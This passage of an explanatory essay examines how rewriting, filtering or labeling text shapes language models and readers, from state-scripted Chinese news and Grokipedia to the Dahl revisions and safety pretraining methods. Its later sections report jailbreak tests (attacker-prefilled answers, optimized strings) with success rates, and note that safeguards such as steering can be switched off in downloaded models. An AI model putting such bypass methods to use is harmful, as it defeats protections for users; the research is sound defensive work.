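The researchers trained each copy of the model on up to 64,000 documents and then fine-tuned it on the same English instructions. They asked each copy 144 questions about Chinese politics, and GPT-4o judged whether the copy's answer was more favorable to the government than the answer of the model without the extra pretraining. If the extra text had no effect, GPT-4o would pick the copy's answer about half the time.

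After training on only 6,400 scripted news articles, the model gave the more favorable answer to nearly 80% of the Chinese questions. Training on unscripted news or ordinary web text also raised the rate, but by less. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the version trained on web text answered yes. The version trained on scripted news answered that China is a democratic country. The version trained on unscripted news also answered no, but described a hybrid system.

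The effect was weaker in other languages. Among them, it was strongest in those that share written characters with simplified Chinese, such as traditional Chinese and Japanese, and smaller in Korean. English answers also changed somewhat.

The same articles would probably have a smaller effect in ordinary pretraining than they did in this experiment. Text seen late in training tends to influence a model more than earlier text, and here the scripted news came just before fine-tuning. Llama 2 had also seen little other Chinese text that could have offset it. Waight and colleagues therefore present the result as a plausible mechanism and don't claim to have reproduced how companies train their models.

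### The same question in two languages

If state-written text mostly affects answers in its own language, a commercial model should describe the Chinese government more favorably in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in both languages, then translated the answers to hide which language each came from. Nine research assistants picked the more favorable answer in each pair. They chose the answer originally in Chinese 75.3% of the time for questions about China and 52.8% of the time, close to chance, for questions about other subjects.

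The researchers repeated the test on more models with a language model as the judge.

| Model | Share of questions about China with the more favorable answer in Chinese |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 68.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus | 88.2% |

The larger model from each company showed the bigger gap, so greater ability did not remove the effect. Several models also gave more favorable answers about Russia and North Korea in Chinese. These figures measure how often one answer was more favorable, but not by how much.

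Researchers' questions may differ from what people actually ask, so the fifth study used real ones. The group took 822 questions that Chinese-speaking users had asked ChatGPT and 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer websites, all mentioning Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. Every model tested was again more favorable in Chinese. By far the most common political use of ChatGPT in the group's sample was writing text such as school essays or work documents, so a slanted answer can end up in new text under a user's name.

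The last study went beyond China and covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of its national language. The researchers chose such countries because a government has the most influence over text in a language that few outsiders write. They asked four models about each country's leaders and institutions, in the national language and in English. The less press freedom a country had, the more the national-language answers favored its government compared with the English ones. In the countries with the freest press, answers in the two languages were similar, or those in the national language were slightly more critical.

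The models in these tests date from 2024 or earlier, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. Waight and colleagues report that they replicated the memorization, two-language and 37-country results with the newest models available when their paper appeared.

### Censorship and other explanations

Two corpora can differ for reasons other than censorship. Baidu Baike and Chinese Wikipedia differ in size and in who writes them, and few people in mainland China can easily edit Wikipedia. Yang and Roberts say they "cannot isolate the effect of censorship". They treat Wikipedia as the closest available approximation to an uncensored Baidu Baike, though it may not be neutral.

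The two-language tests have the same problem. People writing in Chinese might be warmer about China even if no official had interfered, and English-language writing might be unusually harsh. The 37-country comparison makes an explanation specific to China unlikely. The pattern mostly held when the researchers used Spanish or Chinese instead of English as the comparison language, and it was specific to questions about the country itself. But press freedom is correlated with other things, including wealth and the amount of text a country puts online, so the comparison shows only a correlation.

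The pretraining experiment gives the cleanest evidence, because the researchers chose the text and kept the rest of the training the same. Its most informative comparison is between scripted and unscripted news on similar topics from the same years. The difference suggests that the government's scripts have an effect beyond that of Chinese news in general. This comparison does not measure the full effect of media control, since the unscripted articles also came from state-controlled media.

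None of these experiments measured the effect of removing text. Censors delete text as well as write it, and Baidu Baike reflects both. Researchers could measure the effect of the deletions alone by adding pages on the missing people and events to a copy of Baidu Baike, training a model on each version and comparing the results.

### Adding text and rewriting it

Waight and colleagues added slanted articles to a model's training and rewrote none. Rewriting would probably have a stronger effect for the same number of documents, because it also takes the originals away. Imagine a corpus with 100 documents about a protest, of which 10 follow the government's account. If the government publishes 40 more, 50 of 140 documents, or 36%, now follow it, and the other 90 are still there. If a program rewrites 40 of the independent documents instead, 50 of 100 follow the official account and only 50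 others remain. In general, with *n* documents of which *k* are slanted, the share after a change of *m* documents is:

adding: (*k* + *m*) / (*n* + *m*)

rewriting: (*k* + *m*) / *n*

A model's answers may not match these shares exactly. The calculation also assumes that the originals disappear, as they apparently did in Maini and colleagues' safety pretraining but not in recipes that keep both versions.

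Waight and colleagues suggest that an institution influences models most when it produces a lot of text and phrases its main ideas consistently. A company that rewrites web pages with a handful of prompts easily meets both conditions, whatever its intentions. Only some rewriting projects would meet their third condition, which is that the language has little other text and is used mainly in one country. A smaller study in the same paper looked at official vaccination schedules and found signs that public health agencies, like state propagandists, can influence models' answers, an influence most people would welcome.

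Of these studies, the comparison of scripted and unscripted news comes closest to testing rewriting, because both sets cover similar events. But the two sets are different articles with different facts, not versions of the same articles. To test rewriting itself, researchers could train one model on the original articles and another on rewritten versions, then ask both about the events and the people involved. They could also train a third model on a neutral paraphrase, because any rewriting changes style as well as slant.

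### Training toward one value changes others

A developer who rewrites training text to promote one value may also change model behavior that seems unrelated to it. Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*. They fine-tuned copies of eight open models from three families, each copy toward one of 15 values. These included honesty, empathy and creativity, as well as deception and violence for comparison.

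Each training example paired an answer that expressed the chosen value with one that didn't, and the training rewarded the first. In most of the tests, the researchers also instructed the model to express the value. They then compared each copy with the original model.

Some of the side effects were easy to predict. Training toward justice also increased talk of fairness, and training toward creativity increased talk of innovation. Training toward empathy, honesty or respect for the law made models refuse more harmful requests, and training toward violence or deception made them refuse fewer. But training toward creativity reduced refusals even more than training toward violence or deception did, which few developers would think to check for. Scores on standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic hardly changed, so those tests would not have revealed these effects, just as overall accuracy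 had not revealed the difference between the two Chinese encyclopedias.

Training toward each of the 15 values also made the models' language more human-like, and the models expressed more empathy and validated the user more. Arora and colleagues attribute this to training models on values, but the change may have another cause, since it followed even from training toward violence. All the examples came from the same four collections of answers, which may share a warm, agreeable style. Training on a random selection of those examples would show how much of the change is unrelated to the chosen value.

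The labels were also imperfect. A language model labeled the values each answer expressed, and human readers confirmed its labels for violence 99% of the time but for empathy only 38%. The researchers think people tend not to notice empathy in a chatbot's answer because they expect it.

Fine-tuning on pairs of answers is quite different from pretraining on rewritten web pages, so the same side effects may not appear. But Maini and colleagues wrote rewriting prompts that called for gentleness, reassurance and moral guidance together, and they mainly tested harmful requests and general ability. They could ask their existing models the same questions to find out whether the classroom scripts also made the models more flattering, or less willing to write a convincing villain.

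## How the public has reacted

People rarely object to a changed text until somebody compares it with the old one. If the book is well loved, the reaction can then be fast and loud, as it was when Puffin revised Roald Dahl's books.

### The Dahl dispute

Puffin's revised printings of Dahl's books were already on sale when reporters at The Daily Telegraph compared them with older copies. On February 17, 2023, the newspaper reported hundreds of changes and printed many of them next to the original wording. The new copies did carry a notice saying that the publisher regularly reviews the books' language so that everyone can go on enjoying them. But the notice did not list any changes, so a parent who read it would not have learned that Matilda now read Jane Austen instead of Joseph Conrad.

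The novelist Salman Rushdie, who had survived a stabbing six months earlier after decades of threats over his own work, granted that Dahl was no angel but called the revision "absurd censorship". Suzanne Nossel, who then led the writers' organization PEN America, warned that an editor who starts by replacing single words has no principle for deciding where to stop, and may end up inserting new ideas. Matilda's new reading list supports her point about stopping, since the change wasn't needed to remove an offensive word. Nossel also asked people who liked the edits to imagine someone who did not share their values having the same power. A spokesman for the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, also criticized the edits.

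The Roald Dahl Story Company, which controls the rights, replied that the changes were small and carefully considered, and that publishers often review the language of old books when reprinting them. The novelist Philip Pullman, impatient with both sides, suggested letting Dahl's books go out of print if they offend people, and reading newer authors instead. He also pointed out that the original text would survive whatever Puffin did, because so many copies were already in homes, schools and libraries.

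On February 24, a week after the first report, Puffin announced that it would also publish 17 of the books with the older text, as the Roald Dahl Classic Collection. The critics won continued access to the originals, but the revised versions stayed on sale. A child still gets whichever edition an adult buys, and the adult can choose between them only by knowing that both exist.

The critics had several advantages: Dahl is famous, old copies of his books are everywhere, and a newspaper could print the two wordings side by side for anyone to judge. Readers of altered books often lack these advantages, as Spanish readers of *Rosemary's Baby* did.

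### What a ban does to library loans

Library loans are a better measure than angry statements of whether people read differently afterward. *Book Bans in American Libraries* (Ananthakrishnan, Basavaraj and colleagues, 2025) uses monthly loan figures for 38 states from a large library supplier, covering January 2021 to June 2022. During that period, American school districts and public libraries were removing or restricting unusually many books, many of them about race, gender or sexuality.

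The researchers focused on the 25 titles that schools and libraries had banned most often, each more than five times. They compared loans before and after a title's first ban with loans of 349 other books that people had borrowed about as often. In the six months after the first ban, loans of the 25 titles rose by about 12% relative to the other books. Loans of the two groups had followed similar trends before the bans, and the estimate stayed between 10% and 13% when the researchers chose comparison books on the same subjects as the banned ones. Cantoni and colleagues used the same method to study Chinese textbooks.

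The average hides large differences. The figures below for authors and for Twitter are calculated from the researchers' regression results.

| Group | Change in loans after the first ban |
|---|---|
| The 25 most-banned titles | +12% |
| The same titles, in states with no bans | +11% |
| Those by authors with more earlier books | About zero |
| Those by authors with fewer earlier books | +25% |
| Those less visible on Twitter | +2% |
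| Those more visible on Twitter | +25% |
| The other 443 banned titles | +1% |

The increases of 1% and 2% could easily be chance. Bans therefore seem to have worked as advertising only for little-known authors, and only when people heard about the bans. Four-fifths of the banned titles were banned only in batches of eight or more, where no single book got much attention. The Twitter result is hard to interpret because the researchers counted tweets from the whole period, including the months after the bans. A book that more people were reading would attract more tweets for that reason alone.

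The loan figures are state totals, so they cannot show what happened at the schools that removed the books, where pupils may well have read them less. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also caution that a nationwide ban could have a different effect.

Curious readers can get around a ban more easily than a silent edit. A ban identifies a book and usually leaves its text unchanged elsewhere, so anyone who hears of the ban can borrow the original in the next town. After a silent edit, the book stays on the shelf under the same title, and readers don't know that the text has changed. More publicity may not help them either. If a news story had prompted people to buy new copies of *Fahrenheit 451* in 1977, they would have got the expurgated text.

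### When East Germans could check the news

Gläßel and Paula (2020) studied East Germans who could compare two accounts of the same events every evening. In the months before the Berlin Wall fell in November 1989, people were leaving East Germany in large numbers, and state television censored and falsified news of the departures. Most East Germans could also receive West German television, which covered the departures fully, but people in some areas, notably around Dresden, could not.

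For *Sometimes Less Is More*, Gläßel and Paula combined 17,551 ratings of East German state media, taken from weekly surveys, with daily records of what West German news programs had covered. They tested whether approval fell when the gap between East and West German coverage became glaring, and whether it fell more among people who could receive the western broadcasts. Viewers with access strongly disapproved of the blatant censorship, and the researchers conclude that it contributed to the outrage that preceded the revolution.

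Reception depended mainly on distance and terrain, so this is a fairly good natural experiment, though the regions may have differed in other ways. The case is also extreme, because viewers were hearing false accounts of a crisis that affected their own neighbors, and a second channel contradicted those accounts almost immediately. A softened adjective in a children's book, or in one web page among billions, gives people far less reason to be angry.

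Gläßel and Paula also warn that if people turn against news they believe is censored, a campaign that wrongly accuses honest journalists of censorship can do similar damage. Something like this happened in 1982, when governments protested about the Japanese textbooks, partly over an edit that the book's publisher had not made.

Telling people about censorship can change their views even without a rival broadcast. In *Knowing Is Disturbing*, Guo and Kostka (2025) ran a survey experiment with 4,507 people in China, some of whom read descriptions of how the state uses digital surveillance and censorship. Learning about these practices made people less supportive of them, mostly by reducing positive feelings, such as reassurance, and only slightly by adding negative ones. The effects were weaker for censorship than for surveillance, and strongest when people thought the measures were aimed at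 them personally. Hardly anyone would feel personally targeted by the rewriting of a training corpus, so people who learned of it might react more mildly than they did to the Dahl revisions.

### Censorship that nobody notices

The best-known examples of backlash give a misleading idea of how common it is. The Streisand effect, in which an attempt to suppress something ends up publicizing it, is named after the singer Barbra Streisand, who sued in 2003 over an aerial photograph of her house. Jansen and Martin (2015), in *The Streisand Effect and Censorship Backfire*, report that the picture had been downloaded six times before the lawsuit, including twice by her own lawyers. Within a month of the publicity, the count passed 420,000.

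Stories of censorship backfiring are memorable because they are surprising. Jansen and Martin argue that the powerful side usually wins, and that schools and workplaces routinely ban things without backlash. They describe five ways censors limit outrage, including discrediting the target and describing the censorship in harmless terms. The first is to hide the censorship, and if that succeeds, the censor may not need the others.

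Research on the Chinese internet supports this. In her book *Censored*, Margaret Roberts, who also worked on the studies of Chinese encyclopedias and state media, found that people try to get around blatant censorship. According to the Social Science Research Council's summary, she found that subtler methods, such as burying search results or flooding the web with distractions, work better because fewer people are aware of them. People can also get used to censorship they know about. Yang (2024) argues in *Essays on Censorship and Public Opinion in Authoritarian Regimes* that once censorship seems normal, it helps a government keep public support.

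Nobody can count the censorship that has gone unnoticed, but the long-delayed discoveries in Spain and at Ballantine suggest there is a good deal of it and that discovery depends heavily on luck.

### Elon Musk's plan for Grok

In June 2025, Elon Musk told his millions of followers that his company xAI planned to use its model, Grok, to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge" and then train on the result. He said this was because any model trained on uncorrected data contained "far too much garbage".

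The context made people doubt that he cared only about accuracy. Axios reported that he had spent the previous week complaining about Grok's answers. One of those answers, according to Raw Story's *'Far too much garbage'*, was that right-wing violence in America had been more frequent and deadlier than left-wing violence. A 2020 report from a Washington research institute had attributed nearly 60% of terrorist attacks and plots to right-wing groups and 25% to left-wing ones.

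Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, called the plan "Straight out of 1984". He accused Musk of rewriting history because Musk had failed to make Grok share his opinions. AiNews quoted Bernardino Sassoli de' Bianchi, a philosopher of science at the University of Milan, calling the proposal dangerous. Axios saw it as an early case of a practice it expected to spread, as governments and businesses build models that give their preferred answers on subjects from gay rights to disputed borders.

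Musk was right that the web is full of errors, and a model that removed only those would be useful. But the plan was to use Grok to find them, and Grok had learned the answers Musk disliked from much the same text. To get different answers, someone would have to specify which claims Grok should treat as mistakes. Those instructions would affect the result more than the model's reasoning ability would, and xAI did not publish any.

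There is no public evidence that xAI has trained a model on a rewritten corpus. Its known interventions were simpler. In February 2025, according to The Decoder, an employee changed Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, so that it would ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI confirmed the change, called it unauthorized and reversed it. A company can publish or delete a few lines of instructions within minutes, but training on altered documents leaves no such lines to find, and undoing it could mean retraining the model.

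### Grokipedia

The closest thing to a public version of the plan is Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that xAI launched on October 27, 2025, as a rival to Wikipedia. Adair (2026) reports in *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* that Musk said programmers had told Grok to go through Wikipedia's million most popular articles and "add, modify, and delete". Nobody has shown that Grok trains on the resulting articles, but readers can compare them with the originals.

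Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, compared nearly all of Grokipedia with Wikipedia. They collected 883,858 Grokipedia articles within days of the site's launch and matched them with Wikipedia articles of the same title. They then split the texts into overlapping 250-token pieces and scored how similar the pieces' embeddings were, with 1 as the closest possible match. Triedman is a part-time contractor for a branch of the Wikimedia organization, but he did this research independently.

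About 56% of the articles carried a notice that they were adapted from Wikipedia, and these had an average similarity of 0.90. The others averaged 0.77, but some of those also copied Wikipedia word for word. One, on an Indian power station, reproduced the error "Commissioned on 1996". Articles about elected officials and controversial topics differed more from Wikipedia than the rest. In a random sample, Grok had concentrated its rewriting on Wikipedia's best articles, especially in biography, politics, society and history, whereas a program built to repair poor articles would presumably have started with the worst ones.

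The two encyclopedias also rely on different sources. Wikipedia's editors keep a list of websites they consider reliable, unreliable or bad enough to block, and Triedman and Mantzarlis used it to grade both encyclopedias' sources.

| Measure | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to "generally reliable" sources | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Citations to "generally unreliable" sources | 2.9% | 5.4% |
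| Articles citing a blacklisted source | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| The same, for articles without the adaptation notice | 0.9% | 11.7% |

Judging Grokipedia by Wikipedia's rules is a little unfair, but ratings based on outside experts' judgments gave similar results. Grokipedia cited the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront 42 times, while Wikipedia never cited it. Such citations are a tiny share of Grokipedia's total, and most of its citations are to neither the best nor the worst sites on the list.

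Studies disagree about whether Grokipedia cites academic sources more than Wikipedia does. Triedman and Mantzarlis found 19 academic sites among Grokipedia's 100 most-cited sites and two among Wikipedia's. *Epistemic Substitution* (2025) sorted the citations in matched pairs of articles and found that a smaller share were academic in Grokipedia. Grokipedia's share was lower in 69% of pairs among Wikipedia's most-revised articles, and in 88% of pairs in a later sample of 200 core topics, collected in September 2026. Counting all the citations in an article is the better test, because a list of the top 100 sites leaves out most of the sources that either encyclopedia uses.

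Studies of sources do not measure accuracy directly. The evidence on accuracy comes mostly from people who read their own entries. Bill Adair, who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact, found 32 errors in Grokipedia's 5,600-word article about him, or roughly one every 175 words. Only seven were inventions with no apparent source. A second article merged him with a baseball manager of the same name who died in 2002. Both articles carried the label "fact-checked by Grok". Wikipedia's article about him had 700 words and no errors, though he thought it dwelt on trivial events and lacked any criticism of his work. Adair still argues that Grokipedia is good at finding obscure details and that Wikipedia's editors could learn from it.

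The researcher Renée DiResta had a more serious complaint. In *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, she writes that her original entry falsely accused her team at Stanford of censoring 22 million tweets during the 2020 election. She and Adair are experienced at checking claims and know their own lives, so they could spot errors that most readers would miss. But two entries are too few to estimate an error rate for six million articles.

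### Five months without an update

Readers can suggest corrections to Grokipedia, and Grok decides whether to accept them. In its first months it usually decided within about three minutes, but it stopped reviewing suggestions around April 24, 2026.

DiResta and Robertson (2026) published their evidence on August 5 in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone*. They had noticed that some suggested edits had waited for weeks, and wondered whether Grok was avoiding sensitive subjects. So they submitted a plain fact, that SpaceX had begun selling shares to the public, and that suggestion also sat in the queue. They then examined 34,519 pages with 225,496 suggested edits and found no decisions from the previous three months and 13,002 suggestions still waiting. About 480 pages had archived copies from before and after the stoppage, and none of them showed any change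 in the main text.

The record of earlier edits had become unreliable too. A mass rewrite on March 14 apparently removed the passages that many old suggestions were attached to, and the site then relabeled accepted edits as rejected. For the entry on the actress Prunella Scales, nine of ten accepted edits now appeared as rejected, although the article seemed to include their content. The public feed of changes had disappeared by early March.

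By mid-June, some frequent contributors had complained online, and one wrote that an xAI employee had acknowledged the problem without explaining it. Hardly anyone else seems to have noticed. Techdirt's *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia Quietly Stopped Updating In April. Basically No One Noticed* (2026) took this as a sign that the site had few real users. Human suggestions had fallen to about 216 a week on the pages studied, but the site still had an estimated 6.7 million visits in June. People can also encounter its claims without visiting it, because AI systems cite it in their answers. An analysis in March found about 356,000 of these citations, compared with about 25 million for Wikipedia.

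Updates resumed in late September. Adair still found the articles often out of date in November.

### What outsiders can check

Grokipedia is more open than almost any training corpus, because anyone can read the articles and compare them with Wikipedia. But at launch, only the articles adapted from Wikipedia had a public log of Grok's edits. The others, which differed more from Wikipedia, had none. DiResta and Robertson could prove that the text had stopped changing, but only because an independent archive had kept old copies.

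The Telegraph's reporters needed two copies of each book to compare editions, which cost a few pounds. Outsiders cannot make the same comparison with a private training corpus, because usually only the developer has both versions of the text. Dahl's readers also remembered his words from childhood, whereas a training document such as a 2019 web page about tax evasion has no regular readers who might miss a sentence.

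Disclosing how text was rewritten does not guarantee a public reaction. Maini and colleagues published the prompts they used to turn web pages into lessons for schoolchildren, and nothing like the Dahl dispute seems to have followed. The changes affected a small research model and millions of pages that few people had read. Musk's plan drew criticism because he described it in one alarming sentence, and a developer with similar aims could avoid that criticism by saying nothing.

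Outsiders can still question a finished model, as Waight and colleagues did when they compared answers in different languages. Such tests can reveal a slant, but it might come from rewritten documents, filtering, later fine-tuning or what people happened to write on the web. This uncertainty also hurts honest developers, because a company wrongly accused of rewriting its corpus would have to open the corpus to prove otherwise, whereas a textbook publisher facing a similar accusation could produce the earlier edition.

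## Keeping the original and adding notes or labels

An editor who objects to a text can leave every word in place and explain the objections in the margin, so readers can judge them against the original. Similarly, a developer can keep a harmful page in the training corpus and label it as harmful. Both methods keep the offensive or dangerous material, so they depend largely on whether the notes and labels work.

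### The annotated *Mein Kampf*

Adolf Hitler wrote *Mein Kampf*, part autobiography and part political program, between 1924 and 1926. After the Second World War, the Allies gave the rights to the state of Bavaria, which used the copyright to block new German printings until it expired at the end of 2015. On January 8, 2016, the Institute for Contemporary History in Munich published the full text with a scholarly commentary. In *An Unnecessary Undertaking?*, Bahners (2017) calls it the first edition to appear in Germany since 1945.

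The two-volume critical edition of *Mein Kampf* has 1,966 pages and more than 3,500 notes. In *Hitler, Mein Kampf. A Critical Edition*, the publisher, the Leibniz Institute for Contemporary History, says the editors used the notes to clarify Hitler's terms, identify his sources, correct his errors and compare his plans with what the Nazis did after 1933. In the review *Mein Kampf: a new edition*, Umbach (2016) describes a layout with Hitler's text right of center, changes between printings to its far right, and factual notes to its left and below, so readers can't avoid seeing the commentary.

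Andreas Wirsching, the institute's director, shows why readers need the notes with an example in *Hitler, Mein Kampf* (2017), the German Historical Institute London's collection of essays about the edition. Hitler wrote that he went hungry for five years in Vienna while earning his bread as a laborer and minor painter. In fact he had an orphan's allowance and inherited money, which were enough to live on without regular work, although he did end up in homeless shelters for a time. Readers can't learn this from Hitler's text alone, and cutting the passage would have removed the evidence that he lied about his life.

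The edition had critics before it was published. Bavaria withdrew money it had promised. According to The Durango Herald, Germany's Central Council of Jews did not object and hoped the notes would help counter antisemitism, but Charlotte Knobloch, a former president of the council, was worried. The literary scholar Jeremy Adler, who wrote before seeing the finished volumes, argued that "Absolute evil cannot be edited". He thought a scholarly edition would give Hitler the standing of a classic author, and that extremists would pirate the text and search the notes for new material. He was also offended that the editors had surrounded Hitler's words with commentary, as in the Talmud.

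Anyone could already find *Mein Kampf* online or in secondhand bookshops, usually without notes, which weakens Adler's objection. The institute put its own edition online for free in July 2022 so that people searching for the book could find a reliable version.

The historian Götz Aly accepted the idea of an annotated edition of *Mein Kampf* but disliked many of the notes. Hitler wrote that few Jews lived in Linz, where he went to school, and the editors added that there were 587 and that almost none were Orthodox. This supports what Hitler had written, so Aly asked, "Why the lesson?" The editors added no note to Hitler's next claim, that his classmates' hostility to Jews had made him uncomfortable. Aly thought it needed one, because Hitler later won votes by promising to end such divisions among Germans. Aly also complained that the editors showed at length that Hitler was a liar and a racist,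 which readers already knew, but did not explain why so many Germans had found him attractive.

Nobody seems to have measured whether the notes change what readers believe. The London collection reports that there is very little research on who on the far right reads *Mein Kampf* today, or why.

### What content warnings do for readers

Researchers have studied a much shorter kind of note, the content warning, which alerts people to distressing material ahead. *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings* (Bridgland, Jones and Bellet, 2023) combined the results of the existing experiments. Twelve reports met its criteria, according to Life in Mind's *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings*.

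The warnings did not make the material less distressing, and they reliably made people more anxious before seeing it. They did not lead people to avoid it, and in some circumstances they made people more likely to look. They also did not affect how much people learned; PsyPost's *Trigger warnings do not work according to recent meta analysis* (2023) reports no gain in comprehension. Bridgland and her colleagues concluded that nobody should use such warnings "as a mental-health tool". One of the studies behind this result, described in *The use of trigger warnings on social media*, consisted of six experiments and found warnings neither meaningfully helpful nor harmful.

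Supporters also argue that warnings let people choose what to read, and a warning can do that without reducing anyone's distress. The Mental Elf, a site that reviews mental health research, adds that the studies defined and measured warnings differently, which makes the studies hard to compare.

These results strengthen the case for altering a text when the aim is to spare the reader distress. A teacher who worries that hearing the slur in *Huckleberry Finn* will upset students cannot expect a warning on the first page to prevent that. The results have little bearing on the Munich edition, because a content warning, unlike that edition's notes, contains no facts about the text. They apply even less to language models, because developers label text to change what a model writes, not to protect it from distress.

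### Conditional training

A label can do more for a model than for a person, because a developer can train the model on the label and later use the same label to ask for a certain kind of text. Researchers call this conditional training. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, adapted it for pretraining as follows:

1. They split each document into sentences, or into lines if it was computer code.
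2. A program scored each piece, for example for how likely it was to be toxic.
3. They put a "good" marker before every piece that scored well enough and a "bad" marker before the others, and trained the model on all of it.
4. When they used the finished model, they began with the "good" marker, so that it would continue as good text does.

For a document with pieces *x*<sub>1</sub> to *x*<sub>n</sub> and markers *c*<sub>1</sub> to *c*<sub>n</sub>, training raises the value of

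log *p*(*c*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>1</sub>, *c*<sub>2</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub>, …, *c*<sub>n</sub>, *x*<sub>n</sub>)

where *p* is the probability that the model gives to the whole labeled sequence. The model still learns to predict the bad sentences, but it learns them as text that follows a "bad" marker.

The researchers trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens and generated 4,096 short texts with each. The average toxicity score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 after conditional training. The program that scored these texts had also labeled the training data, so both figures would leave out any kind of abuse it missed.

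Filtering out the bad documents also worked well, and it produced the best-behaved models in one of three tests, on code style. But in that test and the one on leaks of personal information, filtering reduced the models' general ability more than any other method did, as measured by how closely their predictions matched those of a much larger model. Conditional training usually kept ability close to that of ordinary pretraining, though the models it produced were worse at writing working code.

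Labeling from the start of training worked better than labeling late. In the test on personal information, the model leaked 0.0013 items per character when labels were used throughout training, and 0.0018 when they were used only in the second half. Neither model was secure. When another model repeatedly wrote new prompts to provoke bad output, the scores kept rising through all ten rounds of attack.

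These models were tiny even for 2023, but Korbak and colleagues point out that Google also used the method on its commercial model PaLM 2 and got good results on toxicity by labeling only a fraction of the pretraining text.

### Warning tags

In safety pretraining, Maini and colleagues labeled only the harmful text. They inserted a special tag, meaning the content may be unsafe, at a random 5% of positions in each flagged passage. This gave a lower attack success rate than using 3% or 10%. The model learns to predict the tag like any other token, so the probability it gives to the tag measures how much the current text resembles harmful text.

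SafeBeam, the steering method mentioned earlier, discards the half of its drafts with the highest values of that probability at each step, then keeps the most natural-sounding of the rest. Suppose four drafts have tag probabilities of 40%, 25%, 3% and 1%. SafeBeam drops the first two, even if they are the most fluent, and keeps the more natural-sounding of the other two. It discards half the drafts every time, even when all of them are harmless.

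With tags and steering, the attack success rate after arithmetic fine-tuning fell to about 8%, 12 to 15 points lower than with rewrites, refusals and moral lessons alone.

Maini and colleagues also tried adding the tags only during fine-tuning, which gave a rate of about 30%. They conclude that tags have to be present from pretraining onward. But they say the comparison model had standard pretraining, so it apparently lacked the rewrites and refusals as well as the early tags. They did not report tagging the harmful originals and leaving out the rewritten text, which is the experiment that matters most for the choice between labeling and rewriting.

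Sam and colleagues found some evidence that tags work as intended. A simple classifier could more easily tell safe pages from harmful ones using a model's internal activations when the safety measures had started early in training, especially if they included tags. In their tests, the program stopped generating text if the model produced the tag, and they suggest that a developer could then show the user a standard refusal.

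### Safety reflections

A randomly placed tag can come before the harmful words it refers to, so the model does not learn to judge what it has just read. *Beyond Safe Data*, a paper from a Tsinghua group presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, introduces Safety Reflection Pretraining to teach this skill. The group divided each document into passages of up to about 100 words, keeping sentences whole where possible. A small safety program judged each passage, and the group inserted the verdict right after it, either "safe", or "unsafe" with a category such as violence. After an unsafe verdict, they also inserted an end-of-text marker so that the model would learn to stop there.

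They added the same verdicts to the conversations used for fine-tuning, so the finished model gives a verdict on the user's request before answering and on its own answer as it writes. It needs no special steering program. In one example, an attacker asked how to break into a car and supplied the beginning of an answer. The model wrote a confused sentence about plastic parts, labeled it as illegal activity and stopped.

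The group trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens, then attacked them in two ways. In the first attack, they gave the model a harmful request and the opening characters of a helpful answer to continue. In the second, they added a computer-optimized string of characters to the request. The table shows the share of attacks that produced a harmful answer.

| Where the group added reflections | Answer begun by the attacker | Optimized string |
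|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 64.2% | 35.7% |
| Pretraining only | 65.5% | 60.2% |
| Fine-tuning only | 17.7% | 7.4% |
| Both | 7.5% | 1.6% |

Reflections in pretraining helped only if fine-tuning contained them too, and most of the improvement came from fine-tuning. Adding them to pretraining still more than halved the remaining successes. The model trained on reflections in both stages also recognized 91.2% of harmful answers, compared with 80.4% for the model that saw them only in fine-tuning. General ability dropped slightly, from 47.6% to 46.8%.

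Frequent verdicts worked best. In a smaller model, the first attack succeeded 21.2% of the time with a verdict every 100 words and 39.4% with a verdict every 300 words.

### One caption under five treatments

The three-sentence caption of the Duluth lynching postcard, which a model turned into a conversation between a child and a parent, shows how these methods differ. Nobody has published labeled versions of the caption, so the last four rows of the table show the result of applying each method's rules to it.

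| Treatment | What the model would train on | The caption's facts |
|---|---|---|
| Full rewrite | A parent explaining a sad picture to a child | Most are missing or vague, and the trees are false |
| Conditional training | The caption, with a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence | All present |
| Warning tags | The caption, with about two identical tags at random points | All present, though a tag may interrupt a phrase |
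| Safety reflections | The caption, followed by a single verdict | All present |
| A historian's note | The caption, followed by the victims' names and the street corner where the mob killed them | All present, with new ones added |

The three labeling methods keep every word, so a developer could later delete the labels and recover the original. But none of the labels explains anything. The program that scored toxicity for Korbak and colleagues was trained on rude online comments, so it would probably mark all three sentences "good", since they insult nobody. The safety program might well label them "unsafe" and "violent". Those labels fit the murders but poorly describe the caption, which soberly records them. A dealer's cheerful advertisement for the same postcard could get the same labels.

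The labels may also keep the facts from reaching users. If the caption were labeled unsafe, the model would learn to stop writing after describing a lynching. SafeBeam would steer it away from sentences like the caption's, because similar sentences were tagged in training. A student who asked what happened in Duluth could then get a vague answer or none, even though the model had been trained on the full account. Researchers could test this by asking a model trained with labels about the content of the flagged pages, with steering on and off. The published tests cover harmful requests and general ability but don't check for this problem.

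A historian's note avoids the problem because it gives the model more to say about the subject. It also takes the most work. The Munich editors needed several years for one book. A model that wrote such notes for millions of pages could invent facts in them, as rewriting models do, but the caption beside each note would remain unchanged.

### Harmful knowledge stays in the model

The main objection to labels is that the model still learns whatever the harmful pages teach. People can use that knowledge if the safeguards fail or if the owner of a downloaded model removes them, for example by switching off steering with SafeBeam.

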